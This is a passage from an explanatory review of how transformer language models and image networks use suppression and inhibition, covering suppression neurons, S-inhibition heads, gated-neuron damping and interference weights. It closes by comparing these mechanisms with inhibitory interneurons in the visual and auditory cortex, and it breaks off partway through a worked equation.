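It isn't obvious why suppression should happen in the last layers. The residual stream is a sum, so subtracting 1 from the logits of all years has the same direct effect in layer 12 as in layer 23. But a neuron in layer 23 reads a stream that already contains a nearly finished prediction. That information would matter a great deal if the amount to subtract depends on how strongly the model is predicting a year, as it does for copy suppression.

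How reliable the weights are as evidence also depends on a neuron's layer. A neuron halfway up GPT-2 Medium has a dozen layers above it that may cancel its contribution or use it for something else, and $e_v$ doesn't account for those layers. Neurons in the last layers have few or no layers above them, so the final shift to suppression is better supported than the labels given to neurons in the middle.

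### Active just before the word they lower

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the group they lower, for instance just before "1970" for a neuron that lowers years. This is the opposite of what one would expect, which is that such a neuron would be active where a year would be wrong.

Their explanation is that the neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. In most text, no year is remotely likely, and lowering a logit that is already very low would have almost no effect. As an invented example, suppose that after phrases like "The bridge opened in", the next token is a year 60% of the time, but the prediction neurons have pushed the combined probability of all years to 80%. A suppression neuron that subtracts 1 from every year's logit reduces the odds of a year from 4 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1, which brings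 the probability down to about 60%. The average loss on whether a year comes next falls from 0.78 to 0.67, even though the neuron lowers the logit of the correct token 60% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues also found many prediction neurons and many suppression neurons for the same group of tokens. They take the two observations together as evidence for an "ensemble hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, each neuron makes an imperfect estimate of whether a year comes next, and because the errors are partly independent, the combined estimate is more reliable and better calibrated than any single one.

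The timing of the activity fits this hypothesis, but it would also fit a simpler one. A neuron might detect that the model is already predicting a year and subtract part of that prediction, without contributing an estimate of its own. L10H7 works much like this when it lowers "Mary". Distinguishing the two requires knowing what makes a suppression neuron fire, which can't be read from its output weights.

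### Neurons that subtract what they detect

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) gives an early example of subtraction tied to detection. In OPT, a family of models from Meta, some neurons fire on one or a few particular tokens and write a vector that removes those same tokens from the prediction. If the current word is "bridge", such a neuron makes a second "bridge" less likely. It responds to the token itself and needs no earlier prediction. These neurons plausibly cancel a side effect of the embedding. When a model uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, the vector for "bridge" also slightly favours predicting "bridge" until some component subtracts it. McDougall and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 Small predicts slightly better without the raw embedding is consistent with this explanation.

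Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, used this relation between input and output to classify neurons in general. For a simple neuron, with one vector of input weights and one of output weights, the classification depends only on the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A cosine near 1 means that the neuron detects a direction in the residual stream and adds more of it, which they called an "enrichment" neuron. A cosine near −1 means that it subtracts the direction it detects, which makes it a weakening neuron, or "depletion" neuron in their terms. A cosine near 0 means that it writes something unrelated to what it detected.

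Most recent open models, including Llama, Gemma and OLMo, use a more complicated kind called a gated neuron. It has two vectors on the input side, a gate vector and a linear input vector, and it adds

$$\text{Swish}(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_{in}\cdot x)\;w_{out}, \qquad \text{Swish}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

to the stream, where $x$ is the normalized stream. For large positive $t$, Swish is close to $t$. For very negative $t$ it is close to zero, and just below zero it dips slightly negative, to −0.28 at its lowest. (Gemma uses a similar function in its place.)

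The second factor, $w_{in}\cdot x$, can have either sign, so one gated neuron can add its output vector in one text and subtract it in another. This matters for the comparison with Dale's principle, and it also undermines the skew test. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged. But reversing $w_{out}$ also reverses the skew of the effects $e_v$. The same neuron could therefore count as a suppression neuron or a prediction neuron, depending on which of two equivalent sets of weights training reached. To recover a meaningful sign, a researcher has to run the model on text and check whether $w_{in}\cdot x$ is usually positive or negative when the gate is open.

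The relation between input and output survives the reversal, since flipping both vectors leaves their cosine unchanged. Gerstner and Schütze used two cosines, each with a cutoff of 0.5, to define six classes. Their running example is a neuron in a model that is predicting the word "review":

| Class | Output and linear input | Output and gate | Typical action with the gate open |
|---|---|---|---|
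| Strengthening | Same direction | Aligned | Detects "review" and adds more of it |
| Weakening | Opposite | Aligned | Detects "review" and subtracts it |
| Conditional strengthening | Same direction | Unrelated | Adds to "review" if, say, the next word should be a verb |
| Conditional weakening | Opposite | Unrelated | Subtracts from "review" under the same condition |
| Proportional change | Unrelated | Aligned | Detects "review", then adds or subtracts it depending on something else |
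| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Writes something it did not detect |

They applied this to 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In every model, the median cosine between linear input and output was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. Strengthening neurons dominated the early-middle layers, and later layers leaned towards weakening neurons. A negative median is a modest result, because it doesn't require most late neurons to pass the 0.5 cutoff, but the pattern held across models from several developers, trained on different data.

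Gerstner and Schütze offer two hypotheses linking these results to the stages of inference. Strengthening neurons may do feature engineering, for example by adding the model's stored information about a person to the residual stream at that person's name, and weakening neurons may do residual sharpening. The tendency towards weakening in late layers resembles the rise of suppression neurons in the late layers of GPT-2 and Pythia, but the two may not be a single finding.

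### Weakening a direction without lowering a word

Neither property implies the other, so these are separate findings. A neuron may detect a signal that the next token is *not* "review" and subtract that signal. This makes it a weakening neuron by the second definition, but it raises "review" rather than suppressing it. Conversely, a neuron might detect that the text is dialogue and lower open parentheses. It is a suppression neuron, but it does not subtract anything it detected.

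How often the two properties come apart is clearest from Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*. They trained ordinary, non-gated transformers with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters, three of each size. For every neuron they found the "reader", the direction in which a small change to the residual stream most increases the neuron's activation, averaged over a sample of text. They then multiplied it by the output vector $v$, which they call the "writer":

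$$m = \langle \bar{u}, v \rangle$$

When $m$ is negative and something moves the stream along the neuron's reader, the neuron's output moves it the other way. Before training, half the neurons have a negative $m$, as expected by chance. After training, 83.2% did in the largest models, rising to 98.5% among the 16 neurons with the strongest coupling in each layer.

To test whether the models had learned this pairing, Oh and colleagues kept all the readers and writers but reassigned them to each other at random. No reassignment matched a trained model on their measure of how closely inputs and outputs correspond. According to Oh and colleagues, *Weakening Neurons* (September 2026), by Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze, uses a related control, sorting the neurons of gated models into strengthening and weakening ones and comparing them with mismatched pairs. Such controls matter because all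 the vectors in a layer may lean in a common direction, which would give even the input of one neuron and the output of another a nonzero cosine.

Oh and colleagues next examined how each neuron in the three largest models affected the prediction. They counted a neuron as clearly moving the logits, up or down, if its effect was more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest logits. About one neuron in 12 met this threshold, and five out of six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. About seven in ten neurons barely moved the logits but had outputs that opposed the direction they read from, and neurons in the following layers responded to that change.

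The other weakening neurons still affect the output. When Oh and colleagues flipped the writers of the opposed neurons, the models' outputs shifted towards common tokens. It is still unclear how subtraction helps later layers, and Oh and colleagues don't settle why training produces it.

### When a closed gate subtracts

The results for gated and non-gated models seem to conflict. Gerstner and Schütze found mostly strengthening neurons in the early-middle layers of gated models. In the non-gated models that Oh and colleagues trained, opposition between input and output weights dominated almost everywhere, and strengthening neurons were concentrated in the last layers. Gurnee and colleagues had seen something similar in GPT-2 and Pythia, where neurons active on most tokens had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of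 the model. Gurnee and colleagues said they did not fully understand this result.

Much of the conflict disappears once we account for Swish's small negative outputs for negative inputs. For example, a conditional strengthening neuron might add to "review" when the next word should be a verb. When $w_{in}\cdot x$ is 1 and the gate input is 2, Swish gives 1.76 and the neuron adds 1.76 times its output vector. If the gate input is −1 instead, Swish gives −0.27, so the neuron subtracts 0.27 times the same vector and weakens the direction it reads.

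Each subtraction is small, but closed gates are common. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) measured ten gated models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, and found that between 62% and 83% of the gates were closed at a typical token. Between 53% and 91% of the neurons in the middle layers were strengthening neurons. This class is broader than Gerstner and Schütze's because Dam and Gopalakrishnan used the sign of the alignment, without a cutoff. Added up over thousands of neurons, the subtractions remove a substantial part of the layer's input.

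This work began with a question about whole layers. Patrawala and colleagues had reported in 2025 that the outputs of adjacent layers partly oppose each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2 in five of seven model families. They proposed that one layer adds candidate features and the next suppresses the inappropriate ones. If so, this would be a form of targeted suppression throughout the model.

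Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by removing the previous layer's contribution $v$ from the input of the next feed-forward layer and observing how that layer's output $m$ changed. They defined the damping as

$$D = \frac{\langle \hat{v},\; m(x - v) - m(x) \rangle}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. If $D$ is 0.3, the layer writes less along $v$ because $v$ is present, by 30% of the size of $v$. In all ten gated models, strengthening neurons with closed gates supplied most or all of the damping, between 71% and 140% of the total. The share can exceed 100% because open strengthening neurons push the other way.

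The damping was indiscriminate, closer to scaling than to lowering chosen words. In all ten models, the next layer damped what the previous layer had just written less than it damped that same layer's contribution taken from a different token. If the next layer were filtering out errors in the previous layer's output, it should damp what had just been written more. On average, a gated layer cancels 15% to 46% of a direction added to the stream, though the effect varies widely between directions and the layer amplifies between a fifth and a third of them.

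To check that the dip in Swish was responsible for the damping, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, while gradually removing the negative part of the function. Across the layers they measured, the average cosine between adjacent layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021. It was −0.170 in a control with the same extra training and an unchanged function. The altered model's loss was 0.165 higher, so removing the dip from a trained model does some harm. Models trained without the dip from the start may not need it, though. Small models trained this way had about a third of the usual damping, and across two training runs Dam and Gopalakrishnan could not distinguish their loss from that of ordinary models.

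## Components that act by blocking other components

A component that blocks another can change the model's prediction without writing much to any logit. In the best-studied case, four heads help keep the model from answering "John" in the same sentence where another head, L10H7, lowers the logit for "Mary".

### Steering the name movers away from "John"

The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so the model's answer depends on what makes them attend to "Mary". Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the name movers' queries, which the heads compute at the last word, "to". They set aside the values, which only carry the name that the head copies, and the keys, which come from the positions of the names themselves. Because "Mary" comes before the second "John", its key can hold little information about which name will repeat.

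The researchers used path patching again, this time replacing only what each head sent to the name movers' queries. For four heads in layers 7 and 8 (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10), this reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John". Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". None of the four had stood out when the researchers patched the direct path to the logits.

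The signal starts with duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" back to the first and record in the stream that the name has occurred before and where. The S-inhibition heads then attend from "to" back to the second "John" and copy this information into the stream at the last position, where the name movers read it.

Suppose the S-inhibition heads add a vector $s$ to that position. If we ignore the rescaling by layer normalization, the raw score that a name mover gives to an earlier token $j$ changes by

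$$\Delta_j = s^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j$$

where the $W$ matrices belong to the name mover. As an invented example, suppose a name mover gives "Mary" and the first "John" a raw score of 3 each, and ignore all other tokens. It splits its attention evenly and copies both names equally. If $\Delta_j$ is −2 for "John" and 0 for "Mary", the softmax now gives "Mary" 88% of the attention and "John" 12%. If full attention to a name would raise its logit by 4, "Mary" now leads by about 3. The S-inhibition heads produced that lead without adding anything to either logit themselves.

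With only two candidates, raising the score for "Mary" by 2 would have had exactly the same effect as blocking the other candidate, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

### A signal that encodes order

The S-inhibition heads and the name movers share the residual stream with every other component, so it isn't obvious how a head in layer 8 can affect the query of one particular head in layer 9. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the connection in the weights of GPT-2 Small. They started from a measure by Elhage and colleagues called the composition score:

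$$CS(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. When the score measures an effect on queries, $W_1$ is the earlier head's OV matrix and $W_2$ is the later head's QK matrix. The score is high if the earlier head writes along directions that the later head reads.

The score was mostly noise for whole heads, and pairs with a known connection didn't reliably score above random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition to split each OV matrix into 64 components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. One component of L8H6 scored five standard deviations above the average for its connection to the name mover L9H9. The other S-inhibition heads also had one or two components that stood out.

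To test whether these components matter, the researchers measured L9H9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John", which they call the inhibition score. Deleting the best-connected component from one head usually reduced the score by 7% to 14%, though deleting it from L7H3 had little effect. They also kept only the best-connected component in each S-inhibition head and deleted the other 63, which reduced the score from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept each head's largest component instead, the score fell to 0.04. The best-connected components therefore contribute far more to the score than their size would suggest, but more than half of the score still depends on the other components.

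Each component writes along only one line, which makes its signal easy to control. Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of L8H10 with a point on its component's line and varied the point's position. They used 200 sentences, half with "Mary" first and half with "John" first. At one end of the line, L9H9 avoided whichever name came first, and at the other end it avoided whichever came second. The replacement vector came from the weights, so it contained no information about the names in the sentence. The component encodes the order of the names, whereas L10H7 lowers the score of a particular word.

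The signal also affects the model's answer. When the researchers swapped it between closely matched sentences, the correct name lost 97.5% of its lead on average, and the model's answer switched in 35% of cases. A vector that other researchers had optimized to switch the answer had a somewhat larger effect, removing 111.5% of the lead on average and switching the answer in 45.1% of cases.

Merullo and colleagues found a counterpart in Pythia-160M, where they identified only one S-inhibition head, L6H6. It acts on the name mover L9H5, again mainly through a single component. Dahiya and Blondin's Pythia heads suppress the repeated name directly, so the Pythia family seems to use both direct suppression and inhibition of other heads. The weight analysis is harder to extend to most recent open models because they encode position by rotating queries and keys, which prevents a clean calculation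 of the composition score for queries.

### Blocking one item or pointing to another

In ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are most active in lists. After "serotonin, dopamine, and", for example, they attend to the items already listed. Lists also make it possible to distinguish blocking from selecting, because blocking one candidate doesn't select another when there are more than two.

Merullo and colleagues built a task in which the first sentence names 3 to 20 things to buy and the second repeats all but one of them in a different order. The model has to supply the missing item. The S-inhibition heads attended to all the repeated items. But when the researchers varied one component's signal, L9H9's attention moved only between the first and last items, with little going to those in the middle.

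Varying three components together gave much finer control. The possible signals fell into regions, and signals from each region made L9H9 attend mostly to the item at one position in the list. When the researchers chose a signal from the region for the right answer, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on three-item lists and to about 51% on eight-item lists, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four items. The regions narrowed as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten items.

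The signal can select the fourth item of eight, so it works more like a pointer than a block. The heads gather information about what to exclude, but the later head receives something closer to a position in a list. Other heads use the same route for a different purpose. L8H3 is strongly connected to L9H9's query and seems to direct L9H9 towards words that would fit next, such as "pork" after "eating". Deleting its main component changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. A name mover's query is therefore a general control input, and S-inhibition is one use of it.

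### Turning a head off

S-inhibition heads change a name mover head's query so that it attends to a different name, which it then copies. The attention-deactivation neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium also act through a head's query, but they move its attention to the first token of the text, where there is almost nothing to copy.

The first token is a marker that is the same in every text. No position can attend to later ones, so the stream at the first position is also the same every time, and so is the vector $v_0$ that a head writes when it attends there. For the median head in one copy of GPT-2 Medium, this vector was 19.4 times shorter than the average vector for other tokens. If $a_0$ is the head's attention to the first token and $b_j$ is the share of the remaining attention that goes to token $j$, the head's output is

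$$h = a_0\, v_0 + (1 - a_0) \sum_{j>0} b_j\, v_j$$

The factor $1 - a_0$ appears because attention weights always sum to one. A head with nothing useful to copy must therefore still attend to something, and any increase in attention to the first token reduces the attention left for the rest of the text. Without this constraint, a neuron that increased $a_0$ would only add a little more of a short, constant vector and leave the rest of the output unchanged.

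Suppose a head places half its attention on the first token, and a neuron then raises that token's raw score by 3. The head's attention to the first token rises to about 95%, and its attention to all other tokens falls from 50% to under 5%. The contribution from those other tokens falls to about a tenth of its previous size. If the neuron leaves their raw scores alone, the shares $b_j$ don't change, so the contribution shrinks without changing direction.

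To find such neurons, Gurnee and colleagues scored each neuron by how much its output would raise a head's raw score for the first token:

$$w_{out}^T\, W_Q^T\, k_0$$

where $k_0$ is the first token's key and the output vector $w_{out}$ has length 1. They then tested neuron 3594 in layer 4, the highest-scoring neuron in that layer for the head L5H0. At randomly chosen positions in the second half of a text, they deleted the neuron's contribution to that head's input and left the rest of the model alone. Where the neuron had been active, the head now attended less to the first token and wrote a longer vector. A neuron with a negative score does the reverse and turns a head on.

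These experiments show that the switch works but not what the model uses it for, because Gurnee and colleagues measured the head's attention and the length of its output without measuring the change in the model's predictions. The median also doesn't show how much heads vary. If a head's vector for the first token is not short, moving its attention there replaces its output with a constant instead of turning it off.

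A component that turns off a head like L10H7 can make the word that head suppresses more likely. Interneurons that inhibit other interneurons can have a similar effect in the cortex.

### Negative weights and selectivity

A neuron has no attention to redirect, but a negative weight on one of its inputs can stop it from firing. Researchers have examined this closely in image-recognition networks, where the sign of a weight is easier to interpret than in a transformer. A unit in such a network typically computes

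$$\text{ReLU}\left(\sum_i w_i h_i + b\right), \qquad \text{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$$

where the inputs $h_i$ are the outputs of earlier units and $b$ is a constant. Since those outputs have also passed through a ReLU, they are never negative. A negative weight therefore always inhibits, and a positive one always excites.

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduces inhibition with a hypothetical unit that detects bananas. A duck's bill is also yellow and curved, so the unit needs a way to avoid responding to it. If the unit has weights of 2 from a yellow detector, 2 from a curve detector and −5 from a feather detector, a banana gives it an input of 4. A duck's bill surrounded by feathers gives it −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. Without the negative weight, the unit would respond equally to both.

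The images that drive a unit's input furthest below zero are of limited use for studying inhibition. The ReLU outputs zero for both −1 and −100, so a network gains nothing by pushing a unit that far down. Such images are also hard to interpret. Hamblin and colleagues showed people the images that most excited a feature in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, and asked them to pick out the image that most inhibited it. People could learn to do this for the first layer but not for later ones.

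Inhibition makes a difference when something else is exciting the unit. Hamblin and colleagues therefore looked for "maximally tense" images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at once. For each image, they multiplied the activity of every unit in an earlier layer by the gradient, the rate at which the later unit's input changes with that activity. They then summed the positive and negative products separately. In the duck example, the sums would be 4 and −5.

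They applied this to a unit in InceptionV1 that earlier researchers had identified as a curve detector. Some tense images contained a curve at the unit's preferred orientation in one place and a curve at an inhibiting orientation in another. These images are easy to understand, and the unit would have responded to them without the negative weights. In other images, the excitation and inhibition came from the same place, and it was much harder to tell what caused each.

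The totals show how an earlier layer contributes to a unit's input, but showing that the negative weights make the unit selective requires removing them. *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, a conference poster by Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), reports "virtual lesions" of inhibitory connections in deep networks. Their theory is that each feature has an "inhibitory surround" of related features that would otherwise activate it by mistake. This surround need not be a region around the unit's receptive field. They report that the lesions support the theory, but the abstract gives no effect sizes.

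### Visual cells that particular features suppress

In a classic example of suppression in visual cortex, a cell's response to stripes at its preferred orientation falls sharply when an experimenter adds stripes at right angles to them. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, found that suppression by particular features extends well beyond this case.

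The researchers recorded from 453 cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaques and 394 in V4, a later visual area, while the animals looked at natural images. They then trained networks, called digital twins, to predict each cell's response to any image. The twins were accurate enough for 443 of the V1 cells and 205 of the V4 cells, and the researchers used them to predict those cells' responses to 1.2 million images.

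Some cells were nearly silent except for a few images. Many others fired steadily at a blank grey screen, and their firing rose or fell from that level depending on the image. In V4, 168 of the 205 cells were in this second group. The images that most suppressed one of these cells resembled each other about as much as those that most excited it, which would be surprising if the inhibition were the same for all images. The suppressing images could differ from the exciting ones in texture, colour or pattern spacing as well as orientation, and weren't simply their opposites.

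A cell's most exciting and most suppressing images together explained 23% of the variation in the predicted responses of this group in V4, compared with 4% when the researchers replaced both with random images. Replacing only the suppressing images with random ones also made the predictions worse. In both areas, features that excited one cell often suppressed another. The same general pattern appeared in three mouse visual areas.

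Much of this evidence comes from the digital twins, but the researchers also checked it against recordings. In cells with steady background firing, the test image that the twin ranked lowest usually pushed the recorded response below the level for a grey screen. Inhibition that would not be visible in a ReLU unit can therefore be visible in these cells, because their firing can drop below its background level. A ReLU unit with a positive constant $b$ would behave similarly.

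These results support a shared computation, in which one feature raises a response and another lowers it, but they are much weaker evidence for a shared circuit. The fall in firing might come from inhibitory synapses onto the cell or from a loss of excitation, and Karantzas and colleagues did not determine which.

### The interference objection

A negative weight may stop a unit from responding to something that doesn't resemble what the unit detects. Networks often represent more features than they have units, which is called superposition. Several features then share each unit, and a later unit that detects one of them also receives signals from the others. Some negative weights may exist only to cancel this interference.

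A small invented network shows how. It has to represent three unrelated features, A, B and C, with two hidden units, $n_1$ and $n_2$. A turns on the first unit, C turns on the second, and B turns on both. Three output units then recover the features:

| Feature present | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Output A: $\text{ReLU}(n_1 - n_2)$ | Output B: $\text{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 - 1)$ | Output C: $\text{ReLU}(n_2 - n_1)$ |
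|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When B is present, it excites output A through $n_1$ and inhibits it through $n_2$. B is a tense input for A by Hamblin and colleagues' measure, although the two features are unrelated. The arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together. If A and C are both present, the hidden units have the same activations as they do for B, and the network outputs B.

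The negative weight in this network is still useful because it stops output A from responding to B. A virtual lesion would produce the same false response here as in the banana unit. Lesions can therefore show that negative weights prevent errors, but not whether those weights reflect a learned contrast between similar things or result from packing many features into few units.

Hamblin and colleagues raised this objection to their own method and tested it in toy models. They trained small networks to output the absolute values of six numbers. An exact solution needs 12 hidden units, and in a network with 12, each input affected only its own output. In networks with 10, 8 or 6 hidden units, inputs also excited and inhibited the outputs for other numbers.

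A second task required inhibition even when the networks had plenty of hidden units. For each of six pairs of inputs, the networks had to report whether exactly one input was on. When both were on, a hidden unit for "either" excited the output and a hidden unit for "both" inhibited it, so the output stayed off. A network can't compute this function without negative weights. But when the researchers reduced the number of hidden units, irrelevant inputs again produced a mixture of excitation and inhibition.

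Nobody knows in advance which features are irrelevant to a unit in a full-sized network, so Hamblin and colleagues tested for interference indirectly. A feature that overlaps with many others should excite and inhibit many units at once. They took 20 units from each of several layers of InceptionV1 and checked whether the units in a layer had the same top images. The images that excited each unit most were nearly all different from unit to unit, but the tense images, those with the most excitation and inhibition combined, were shared more in deeper layers, as expected from interference. Tense images are therefore more convincing evidence about the curve detector, which is in a fairly early layer, than they would be about a real banana unit near the end of the network.

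### Measuring which weights help

In a language model, researchers can test a weight by removing it and measuring how much the loss changes. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, did this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its feed-forward neurons with 4,096 learned features that are easier to interpret, and calculated all of the direct weights, about 331 million, between connected pairs of tokens, positions, features and logits.

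Large weights were often useless. For example, the strongest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, and Turner and colleagues attribute it to interference. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01. A large negative weight is therefore poor evidence by itself that a model has learned to block something.

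Standard methods can also miss effective inhibition. If an inhibitory input has turned a feature off completely, a small change in that input usually doesn't change the feature's output, so a gradient-based method attributes no effect to the input. Turner and colleagues instead calculated what the feature's output would have been without the weight, so they could count such cases.

One of their features shows inhibition that interference doesn't explain. It fires at line breaks in blocks of code, but its direct weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive. Its strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens, such as indentation. In code, line breaks and indentation receive similar excitation through the attention heads. The negative weights raise the excitation required for the feature to fire at an indentation, so it fires only at the line break.

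Indentation in a block of code is thus a tense input for this feature, as a duck's bill would be for the banana unit. The negative weights from whitespace were among the feature's most effective and most helpful, and removing them increased the model's loss. This is stronger evidence of useful inhibition than a tense image alone, but it comes from one feature in a model about one-fortieth the size of GPT-2 Small.

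## Comparison with inhibitory interneurons in cortex

Learning can strengthen or weaken the synapses of cortical interneurons but doesn't normally make them excitatory. Interneurons contact particular parts of particular cells and continuously exchange signals with those cells, which makes them important for keeping cortical activity stable. A suppressing head or neuron may share only some of these properties.

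### Three classes of interneuron

Neuroscientists sort most cortical interneurons into classes by a molecule each cell makes. Parvalbumin (PV) cells are the most common class, according to *Context-dependent activation of V1 parvalbumin interneurons enhances visual discrimination* (Kukovska, Wilmes et al., 2025). They contact pyramidal cells on and around the cell body, near where the pyramidal cell generates its spikes, so they can reduce its response to almost any input. Somatostatin (SOM) cells contact the dendrites, the branches where most excitatory inputs arrive, and can weaken inputs on one branch more than on another. Cells that make vasoactive intestinal peptide (VIP) mainly inhibit SOM cells. These classes don't cover every interneuron, and some researchers count Id2 cells as a fourth major group.

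VIP cells can make pyramidal cells fire more by inhibiting the SOM cells that inhibit them, an effect called disinhibition. Suppose a pyramidal cell receives 10 units of excitation and 6 units of inhibition from SOM cells, for a net input of 4. If VIP cells become active and cut the SOM inhibition to 2, the net input doubles to 8.

Behavioural evidence from mice fits this circuit. In *Different Inhibitory Interneuron Cell Classes Make Distinct Contributions to Visual Contrast Perception*, Cone, Scantlen and colleagues (2019) used optogenetics, which makes chosen cells respond to light, to activate one class of interneuron at a time in the visual cortex. The mice had to detect small increases in contrast. Activating PV or SOM cells made them worse at this, and activating VIP cells made them better. The experiment didn't trace the connections between these cells, and the mice could also learn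 to detect the VIP activation itself without a visual stimulus.

The attention-deactivation neurons in GPT-2 Medium can have a similar effect when they turn off a head that lowers a word's score. In both cases, one component reduces the inhibition that another produces, but the mechanisms differ. A VIP cell releases GABA onto a SOM cell, which then fires less. The GPT-2 neuron only draws the head's attention to the first token, and no component sends the head a negative signal.

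### Dividing and subtracting

Two studies from 2012 give some support to the idea that PV cells scale responses and SOM cells subtract from them. If this were true, PV cells would correspond to the few GPT-2 neurons that change the certainty of a prediction, and SOM cells to suppression neurons.

Atallah, Bruns and colleagues (2012), in *Parvalbumin-Expressing Interneurons Linearly Transform Cortical Responses to Visual Stimuli*, used light to raise and lower the activity of PV cells in mouse visual cortex while recording from pyramidal cells near the surface. This strongly changed how much the pyramidal cells fired but only modestly changed which stimuli they preferred. If $r$ is a cell's normal response to a stimulus, its response under the light was close to

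$$r' = \max(0,\; a\,r + b)$$

where $a$ scales the response and $b$ shifts it. Both terms contributed.

In *Division and subtraction by distinct cortical inhibitory networks in vivo*, Wilson and colleagues (2012) found that PV cells mostly divided their targets' responses and preserved the targets' selectivity, while SOM cells mostly subtracted from the responses and sharpened selectivity.

Subtraction sharpens a cell's tuning by increasing the ratio between its strongest response and the others. Suppose a cell fires at rates of 10, 6 and 2 for stripes at three orientations. Halving these rates gives 5, 3 and 1, so the response to the best orientation is still 1.67 times the response to the next. Subtracting 3 from the original rates instead gives 7, 3 and 0, because a firing rate can't be negative. The cell now responds 2.33 times as strongly to the best orientation as to the next, and not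 at all to the third.

Later experiments made it hard to assign one operation to each class. El-Boustani and Sur (2014), in *Response-dependent dynamics of cell-specific inhibition in cortical networks in vivo*, found that the effect of SOM cells in mice depended on timing. With small visual stimuli, SOM cells responded later than their targets and subtracted from the targets' responses. With large stimuli, they responded at the same time as their targets and divided the responses instead. Seybold, Phillips and colleagues found that activating either PV or SOM cells in auditory cortex produced a mixture of division and subtraction. Even cells recorded simultaneously often changed in different ways.

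The effect also depends on the strength of the light. The review *Somatostatin-Expressing Inhibitory Interneurons in Cortical Circuits* contrasts the 2012 results with a study by Lee and colleagues, in which stronger activation of PV cells appeared to subtract and narrowed the tuning of the cells they inhibit. It relates the conflict to the "iceberg effect", in which a firing threshold hides the weaker part of a cell's input. Suppose the invented cell receives inputs of 11, 7 and 3 and fires only for the part above 1, which gives the same rates of 10, 6 and 2. Dividing the inputs by 1.25 gives rates of 7.8, 4.6 and 1.4, which is close to simple scaling. Dividing them by 4 gives 1.75, 0.75 and 0, so strong division of the input can narrow the tuning as subtraction does. Seybold and colleagues showed in a simple network model that thresholds and network activity can also turn subtraction in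 single cells into division across the network, or the reverse.

Silencing a class of cells doesn't simply have the opposite effect of activating it. In *Asymmetric effects of activating and inactivating cortical interneurons*, Phillips and Hasenstaub recorded from the auditory cortex of awake mice. Silencing SOM cells increased the gain of responses to tones, and silencing PV cells weakened tuning, which is nearly the reverse of what the 2012 division of labour would suggest. *Laminar-specific control of response gain and orientation-tuning by parvalbumin-expressing inhibitory interneurons* (Vafaei, Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect of PV cells on gain and tuning in marmosets differs between cortical layers.

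Whether an interneuron subtracts from its target's response or divides it depends on the stimulus, the strength of the activation and the surrounding network, although the sign of its synapses is nearly constant. By contrast, the direct effect of most suppression neurons on a logit is always an addition or subtraction, because the residual stream is a sum, and training determines the sign.

Copy suppression is a partial exception, since L10H7 subtracts more from a word that the model predicts more strongly. Inhibition that grows with excitation can amount to division. If an interneuron always removes 30% of a cell's excitation, inputs of 10 and 4 become 7 and 2.8, which is the same as multiplying both by 0.7. PV cells may well divide in this way, since they often share the excitatory inputs of the pyramidal cells they inhibit. But there is no reason to expect L10H7 to remove a constant fraction,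 because its attention rises steeply with the match between the prediction and the earlier word. It also suppresses one word or a small family of words at a time, whereas dividing a pyramidal cell's responses affects every stimulus the cell responds to.

### When extra drive lowers inhibitory activity

Pyramidal cells excite each other, and in some circuits they do so strongly enough that their activity would grow without limit if inhibition didn't grow with it. Such a circuit is called an inhibition-stabilized network. Driving its inhibitory cells harder can make them fire less, an effect that wouldn't be expected from the behavior of a single interneuron.

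Two equations are enough to show this. Let $E$ be the activity of an excitatory population and $I$ the activity of an inhibitory one, and let $h_E$ and $h_I$ be the inputs that each receives from outside. When the network is at rest, each population's activity equals its total input:

$$E = 2E - 2I + h_E, \qquad I = 2E - I + h_I$$

The excitatory population excites itself and the inhibitory population with a weight of 2. The inhibitory population inhibits the excitatory one with a weight of 2 and itself with a weight of 1. Solving the equations gives

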